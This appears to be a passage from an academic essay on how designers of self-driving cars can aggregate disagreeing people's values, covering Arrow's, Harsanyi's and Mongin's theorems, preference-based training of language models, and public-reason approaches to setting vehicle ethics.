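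Kolker and colleagues recommend their planner for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny, since the computing it requires can grow exponentially. The insulin case has only 286 combinations of state and time. The researchers leave the choice of theories and ranks to the people who must approve the system, such as its owners, regulators or those it affects. These people can express uncertainty only by giving two theories the same rank. Whether they are 60 or 95 per cent confident in U, they must either rank it equal to K or let it overrule K whenever the two conflict.

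## Disagreement among the people affected

The owners, regulators and road users who have to approve a car's ethical settings may each feel certain which theory is right and still disagree. A designer who wants to respect them all could look for a formula that combines everyone's preferences into one set for the car. Two theorems from the 1950s show how much such a formula can do.

### Arrow's theorem

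Suppose the three people in the cyclist example rank the acts. The cyclist puts waiting first, the wide pass second and the close pass last. The passenger is in a hurry but does not want to hurt anyone, so she puts the wide pass first, the close pass second and waiting last. The oncoming driver wants the car to stay in its lane and puts the close pass first, waiting second and the wide pass last. Two of the three then prefer waiting to the wide pass, two prefer the wide pass to the close pass, and two prefer the close pass to waiting. The majority's preferences run in a circle, although each person's ranking is consistent. If the car holds a vote between two acts and then between the winner and the third, any of the three acts can win, depending on which pair comes first.

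The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785. In 1951 Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states his result for any procedure that turns the rankings of a group into one social ranking. If there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever rankings people have.
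- Social ordering: the result is always a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y.

Arrow called these conditions value judgements, and a designer may give up one of them. Relaxing the social ordering condition does not help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, the procedure gives power to a group whose members each hold a veto.

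Restricting the preferences considered is more promising. Suppose people disagree only about the price of a serious injury, and each prefers prices closer to her own figure. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting then never runs in a circle, and that the median price beats every other. If three people favour $0.8 million, $1.5 million and $4 million, they will settle on $1.5 million and the car will make the close pass. This helps a defender of the neutrality claim, because a vote can set the price. But if people also disagree about how much extra weight to give cyclists, they have to choose two numbers at once, and majority voting can run in a circle again.

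Arrow also restricted his procedures to rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. A designer who thinks it does make sense can add utilities, which is another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 uses people's preferences among gambles. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out its three assumptions. Each person's preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The preferences that a planner adopts on behalf of society meet them too. And the planner respects unanimity, so that she is indifferent between two gambles if everyone is, and prefers the first if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the second. It follows that

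W(p) = a₁ × U₁(p) + … + aₙ × Uₙ(p) + b

where p is a gamble, Uᵢ(p) is its expected utility for person i, each aᵢ is a positive weight and b is a constant.

The proof starts from two gambles that have the same expected utility for every person. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the planner must be too. Her expected utility can therefore depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. All these expected utilities are averages over possible outcomes, and the only way to build one such average from others is to add them with weights. The theorem does not contradict Arrow's, because it concerns one fixed set of preferences, and the weights may change when people's preferences do.

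The theorem does not fix the weights, so planners who weight the cyclist's risk differently can satisfy every assumption and still choose different acts, as the cyclist example showed. Harsanyi recognised in 1955 that each planner would use her own weights. Mongin and Pivato regret that he later abandoned this insight and rescaled people's utilities to make the weights equal, which the theorem does not justify.

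Harsanyi thought he had given utilitarianism a new foundation, but the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent a person's choices among gambles, whereas utilitarians add up well-being. Suppose a cautious person would have a well-being of 0 in the worst outcome, 50 in a middling one and 100 in the best. She is indifferent between the middling outcome and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, so the middling outcome has a utility of 0.8 for her. A second person is not cautious, and his utility is his well-being divided by 100. If a planner can raise either the first person's well-being from 0 to 50 or the second's from 0 to 70, Harsanyi's sum with equal weights rises more if the planner helps the first (0.8 against 0.7), but a utilitarian would help the second because that adds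 more well-being (70 against 50).

Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, states the objection in terms of measurement. The axioms establish only how a person ranks gambles, and if U represents her ranking, so does U cubed (as long as U is positive). Utilitarians need to know how large the gaps between outcomes are, and cubing changes them. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that well-being has a precise scale of its own against which one could check the utilities. If she is right, the 50 and the 70 in the example mean less than they seem to. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They accept that the objection shows the axioms do not make utility a measure of well-being, but they think further axioms might, and that each proposal needs its own assessment.

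A designer can use a weighted sum without settling this dispute, but she cannot claim that the theorem determines her weights or shows that people's willingness to gamble measures how much they stand to lose.

### When pooling overrules everyone

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, as people do at a roulette table, but road users often disagree about the facts as well as about what matters.

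Suppose a city is deciding whether to open a riverside route to self-driving vans. The route will reduce traffic on one bank of the river and increase it on the other, but nobody knows which bank will benefit. Nora lives on the north bank and Saul on the south. Each values less traffic on their own bank at +1, more traffic at −2 and no change at 0. Nora is 90 per cent sure that traffic will fall on the north bank, so she values the route at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. Saul is 90 per cent sure that it will fall on the south bank, so he also values the route at 0.7, and both want it opened.

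A planner who pools their beliefs and values separately gets an average probability of 50 per cent. Whichever bank gets the relief, one of them gains 1 and the other loses 2, an average of −0.5. She therefore gives the route an expected value of −0.5 and rejects it, although everyone affected is in favour.

Many people would expect a careful designer to work this way, taking her probabilities from experts and her values from the public. A better method of averaging would not solve her problem. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people and a planner all maximise expected utility, each with their own probabilities, the planner can respect the two people's unanimous preferences only if those people have the same probabilities or the same utilities. The proof assumes that the two people agree about at least one pair of options. For each state, the planner multiplies her probability by her utility,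 which gives one product. The weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities contains two products for each state. If the people share their probabilities, these factor out, leaving Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. If they share their utilities, those factor out, leaving a weighted average of probabilities. If they share neither, the two products cannot be combined into one unless one person's weight is zero. There are some exceptions with more than two people.

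The planner may still be right to overrule Nora and Saul. The route gives each of them a certain loss of 0.5 plus a bet of 1.5 on which bank will get the relief. Nora accepts the loss because she values her side of the bet at 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.2, and Saul values his side the same. Economists call their agreement spurious unanimity, because each supports the route only in the expectation of winning at the other's expense.

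Agreement is a stronger reason to act when people agree for the same reasons. If Nora and Saul used the same probabilities and both still expected to gain, the averages would show a gain too. It also matters whether they would still agree after sharing their evidence. If Saul would change his mind after reading a traffic survey that Nora has seen, his present support is a poor reason to open the route. If they have told each other everything they know and still disagree, the planner has no obviously better probability to substitute for theirs, and she may simply be imposing her own opinion if she tries.

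Who bears the loss also matters. People can reasonably insist on taking their own risks, but a passenger and an oncoming driver who both favour a close pass are risking the cyclist's safety. Mongin and Pivato describe a planner who must choose between respecting what people want before they know the outcome and respecting what they would want afterwards. She can do both when everyone uses the same probabilities.

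### Training on pooled preferences as a vote

Developers of language models also pool preferences, often without describing it as voting. They show many people pairs of answers, ask which is better, fit a score to each answer and train the model to produce answers with high scores. In the usual statistical model, the probability that a person picks x over y is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of x − score of y))

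This model treats all the answers as if they came from one person who sometimes makes mistakes. When they come from people who disagree, and every pair comes up equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by how many comparisons each one wins, because the fitting makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. This is the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that MacAskill proposed for ethical theories that only rank acts.

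Suppose a developer asks 100 people about the cyclist example. Fifty-five rank the close pass first, waiting second and the wide pass last. Forty-five rank waiting first, the wide pass second and the close pass last. The close pass wins 55 per cent of its comparisons. Waiting wins 45 per cent against the close pass and 100 per cent against the wide pass. That is 72.5 per cent overall, so waiting gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that about 63 per cent of people prefer waiting to the close pass, but only 45 per cent do. If the developer leaves the wide pass out of the comparisons, the close pass gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind. This violates Arrow's condition about irrelevant alternatives, and it gives whoever decides which pairs people see some control over the result.

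Mazeika and colleagues used an explicit vote in 2025 when they retrained a model to match a simulated citizens' assembly. They measured how well the model copied the assembly, which cannot establish whether the assembly combined its members' views fairly.

Training of this kind also usually forces people to choose when they cannot decide, which Benavoli and colleagues criticised in the same year. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, work out how to respect people who hesitate. They give each person a set of utility functions and say that she reserves judgement between two gambles when these functions rank them differently. The ordinary Pareto condition does not apply if some people prefer A to B and the rest reserve judgement. Kurata and Nakamura therefore add the condition that if nobody thinks B is at least as good as A, the planner should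 not think so either.

They prove that a planner meets this condition exactly when, for every combination of valuations made by taking one utility function from each person's set, her own set contains some weighted sum of those functions. The proof assumes that there are two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, whichever valuation they use. If the cyclist, the passenger and the oncoming driver each hesitate between two valuations, the planner must account for all eight combinations. In particular, she has to keep any valuation that everyone finds plausible. If everyone reserves judgement between waiting and the close pass, so must she. This seems an honest way to pool their views, but the car still has to do something, and the designer again has a range of valuations and no agreed way to choose within it.

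### Himmelreich and Keeling

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that designers of self-driving cars need political philosophy more than formulas or moral theories. In Communications of the ACM, he discusses whether the cars should turn left across oncoming traffic. A single turn is hardly dangerous, but a large fleet that makes such turns will injure people, and one that drives round the block instead will waste people's time. A utilitarian would probably recommend the turns. Himmelreich objects that it is an open question whether any one moral theory is correct, and that even a correct theory would not justify rushing to put its answer into every car, because people should be free to act on their own beliefs within reasonable limits. Data about people's behaviour will not settle the matter either, because how likely drivers are to stop at a crossing may depend on the pedestrian's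 race, and because people also disagree about how to resolve disagreements.

He wants regulation to respect reasonable pluralism, individual freedom and legitimate authority, and suggests letting passengers set some of the car's parameters themselves. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, oppose leaving such choices to individuals. They cite the finding that people approve of cars that save the most lives but would rather buy ones that protect the buyer. If everyone chose for themselves, they might all end up with cars that most of them thought were worse. The objection is weaker for settings that disadvantage only the passenger. She can be left to decide whether her car waits longer behind cyclists, but someone else should limit how closely it can pass them.

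Himmelreich has also written that people face a social choice, which calls for a compromise between their values. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, agrees that a good solution needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough. If the problem were only one of social choice, people's preferences would determine the right answer, whatever they were. But if a society chose immoral principles for its cars, their immorality would be a reason to reject them. And if killing someone is worse than letting someone die, designers have a reason to build that distinction into the cars even where most people deny it.

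In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, he will hit and kill the pedestrians, but if it accelerates into him, only he will die. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, because a duty to kill the motorcyclist would be too demanding. On this view, a vote to make every car accelerate would not create such a duty.

Keeling also doubts that moral arguments must lead to unpopular rules, because the case for laws against theft and murder is partly moral and nearly everyone accepts those laws. But people do not already agree about the close pass, as they do about murder. Keeling's examples show that some moral arguments can win broad acceptance, and they leave open what a government should do about the others.

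### Building on shared commitments

Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, look for a position between these two. They worry that Himmelreich's view can be read as justifying any compromise people happen to accept, and Keeling's as testing compromises against a single moral doctrine that many reasonable citizens reject. They propose to start from moral commitments citizens already share, so that the justification is both moral and political from the beginning. Rawls called such shared ground an "overlapping consensus", because people may accept the same principle for different reasons. For example, a Kantian may think treating people as objects is wrong in itself, while a utilitarian may think a firm rule against it makes society happier.

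They apply this to everyday driving as well as to crashes. A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room may increase its own risk of hitting an object, and whoever programs it to do so has made a moral judgement. One could defend the manoeuvre because a cyclist is easier to hurt, or because the car's speed and mass create most of the danger and it would be unfair to make the cyclist bear it. The first reason appeals to harm and the second to fairness, so people may accept one and reject the other. The designer has to distribute risk in both settings, although injury is almost unavoidable in a crash and unlikely in ordinary driving.

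Their method is a version of reflective equilibrium, Rawls's name for adjusting judgements about cases and general principles until they fit together. It has four steps:

1. Find out which relevant commitments all reasonable citizens share. Surveys, existing law and philosophical argument can all help.
2. Fit these commitments into a system, looking for conflicts. For example, a right to mobility may conflict with the principle that nobody may impose a serious health risk on others.
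3. Treat no commitment as immune to revision. Different revisions will produce several rival systems.
4. Choose the system that is most plausible in light of all the commitments.

Brändle and Schmidt give two reasons for preferring this to political bargaining. First, a bargain lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it, whereas people have their own reasons to keep a rule that fits their sense of justice. Second, citizens who could have reached the rule by reflecting on their own beliefs are, in an important sense, governing themselves.

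These are good reasons if citizens can reach the last step together. But people who share every commitment may weigh them differently, as Brändle and Schmidt acknowledge. Two citizens may both believe in mobility and in protecting cyclists. If one prices an injury at $1 million and the other at $2 million, they will favour different acts for the vehicle behind the cyclist, and each may find her own system more plausible. Further research can reveal this difference without showing which of them should give way.

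### Testing public attitudes against theories

Savulescu and colleagues offer a more practical procedure for deciding how cars should behave, which uses both public attitudes and ethical theories. They consult both because popular opinion has often been prejudiced, while philosophers also disagree and rely on their own intuitions. Researchers first screen survey results, discarding answers that depend on wording or mood and checking that the sample is representative. Policymakers and other deliberators then compare the remaining attitudes with the main ethical theories. An attitude gains support from each theory that fits it, and they should discard any attitude that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is.

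Savulescu and colleagues try this approach on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should kill. Participants tended to spare women over men, but Savulescu and colleagues discard this preference because utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and contractualism give no reason for it. Participants also preferred to save more people. Utilitarians agree, and so would contractualists who imagined not knowing which person they would be. On one reading of Kant, the car should toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five, so that everyone has an equal chance. Savulescu and colleagues overrule this reading, partly because only 2 of 109 people in another study chose the coin toss.

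The result for age is less definite. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might save a child of ten over a person of eighty but toss a coin between people of ten and twenty. The German and European rules would forbid this policy. On disability, they point out that a popular preference may rest on a factual mistake. Most people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled, and many disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives. A designer who took such a preference from a survey and treated it purely as a value would put a false belief into her utilities.

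The screening is harder than they suggest, because a test for one kind of framing can miss another. They regard the Moral Machine's results as fairly robust, partly because people answered the same way whether they saw words or pictures. But when Bigman and Gray let people choose to treat children and old people equally, most did.

Comparing public attitudes with ethical theories is also a kind of vote, in which two of the three theories supported counting lives and outvoted the third. The result depends on how one counts theories, as it does for a designer who follows the most probable theory. Savulescu and colleagues say they have no ready method for handling an attitude that some theories support and others reject. They suggest giving more weight to theories that match public opinion, which lets the majority decide some of these cases.

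### Agreeing on a whole decision model

These procedures can settle parts of a decision model. Citizens who disagree about much else can agree that a car should not distinguish between outcomes by the victim's religion or sex, and that it should count injuries to people outside it. They can also share many beliefs about probability, since Brändle and Schmidt include injury statistics in the common ground. They are less likely to agree on which cyclists to compare this one with, or how many false alarms to accept for each pedestrian detected. Agreement on utilities might rule out valuing a serious injury at $1,000 or $1 billion, but even a range of $1 million to $2 million would not settle what the car should do behind the cyclist. Few people have a considered opinion about the decision rule, so asking them whether caution should apply to one manoeuvre or to a whole fleet would rarely uncover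 an existing commitment.

Even agreement on every part may not produce an acceptable whole. Suppose three citizens vote on the cyclist example by answering two questions:

| | Should the passenger's delay count? | Is an injury worth less than $1.6 million? | Act this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First citizen | Yes | Yes | Close pass |
| Second citizen | Yes | No | Wait |
| Third citizen | No | Yes | Wait |
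| Majority | Yes | Yes | Close pass |

If the delay counts and avoiding an injury is worth less than $1.6 million, the close pass has the lowest expected cost. A designer who builds the model from the majority's answers will therefore produce a car that makes the close pass, although two of the three citizens want it to wait. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The designer could instead ask the citizens to vote on the act, and the car would wait. But they cannot vote on every situation a car will meet, so she needs a model that extends their verdicts to new cases. The two citizens who chose waiting had different reasons, and she cannot learn from the vote which reason to program. If a cyclist would delay the car for an hour, the second citizen would probably want the car to pass, while the third would still want it to wait.

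### Treating cars like human drivers

Where citizens agree on little, Brändle and Schmidt consider the stopgap of holding self-driving cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers. A car could impose the risks that courts and legislatures already accept from human drivers, and regulators would have to add only tests and liability rules. The advantages are that the rules already exist, they came from democratic institutions, and a car that followed them more reliably than people do would probably make the roads safer.

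Brändle and Schmidt object to having autonomous vehicles follow traffic law. The law relies on terms such as "anticipatory driving", which people learn to apply but engineers struggle to turn into code. They also argue that this approach wastes an opportunity, since machines could follow better rules than any human driver could manage.

The more immediate problem for the designer is that traffic law mostly specifies what drivers may not do. Where the law permits both waiting behind a cyclist and passing at a given distance, some drivers wait and others pass. If the car is treated like a human driver, the designer may program either act, but she still has to choose one. The law can leave this choice to human drivers because each decides separately, whereas the designer's choice will apply to every car in the fleet.

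A designer of self-driving cars might try to copy what human drivers do. If 30 per cent of them wait, her cars could wait 30 per cent of the time. But she would then have to copy drivers who stop less often for some pedestrians than for others, or decide which habits to leave out.

Regulators face a similar choice when they decide how safe a car must be. Suppose that a close pass by a typical driver exposes a cyclist to a risk of 6 in ten million, and one by a careful driver to a risk of 3 in ten million. A car that exposes the cyclist to a risk of 4 in ten million would be safe enough if the standard is the typical driver, but not if it is the careful one. Brändle and Schmidt accept that regulators could not license the cars without some agreement on what counts as an adequately responsible driver.

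They therefore take seriously the possibility that a society should not allow self-driving cars. They imagine a Kantian who cannot in good conscience use cars that follow utilitarian values, and who gradually loses access to transport as those cars replace the others. A ban would protect her. But if the cars would injure fewer people than human drivers do, a ban would also expose other road users to injuries that the cars could have prevented, and those road users could ask for a justification too.
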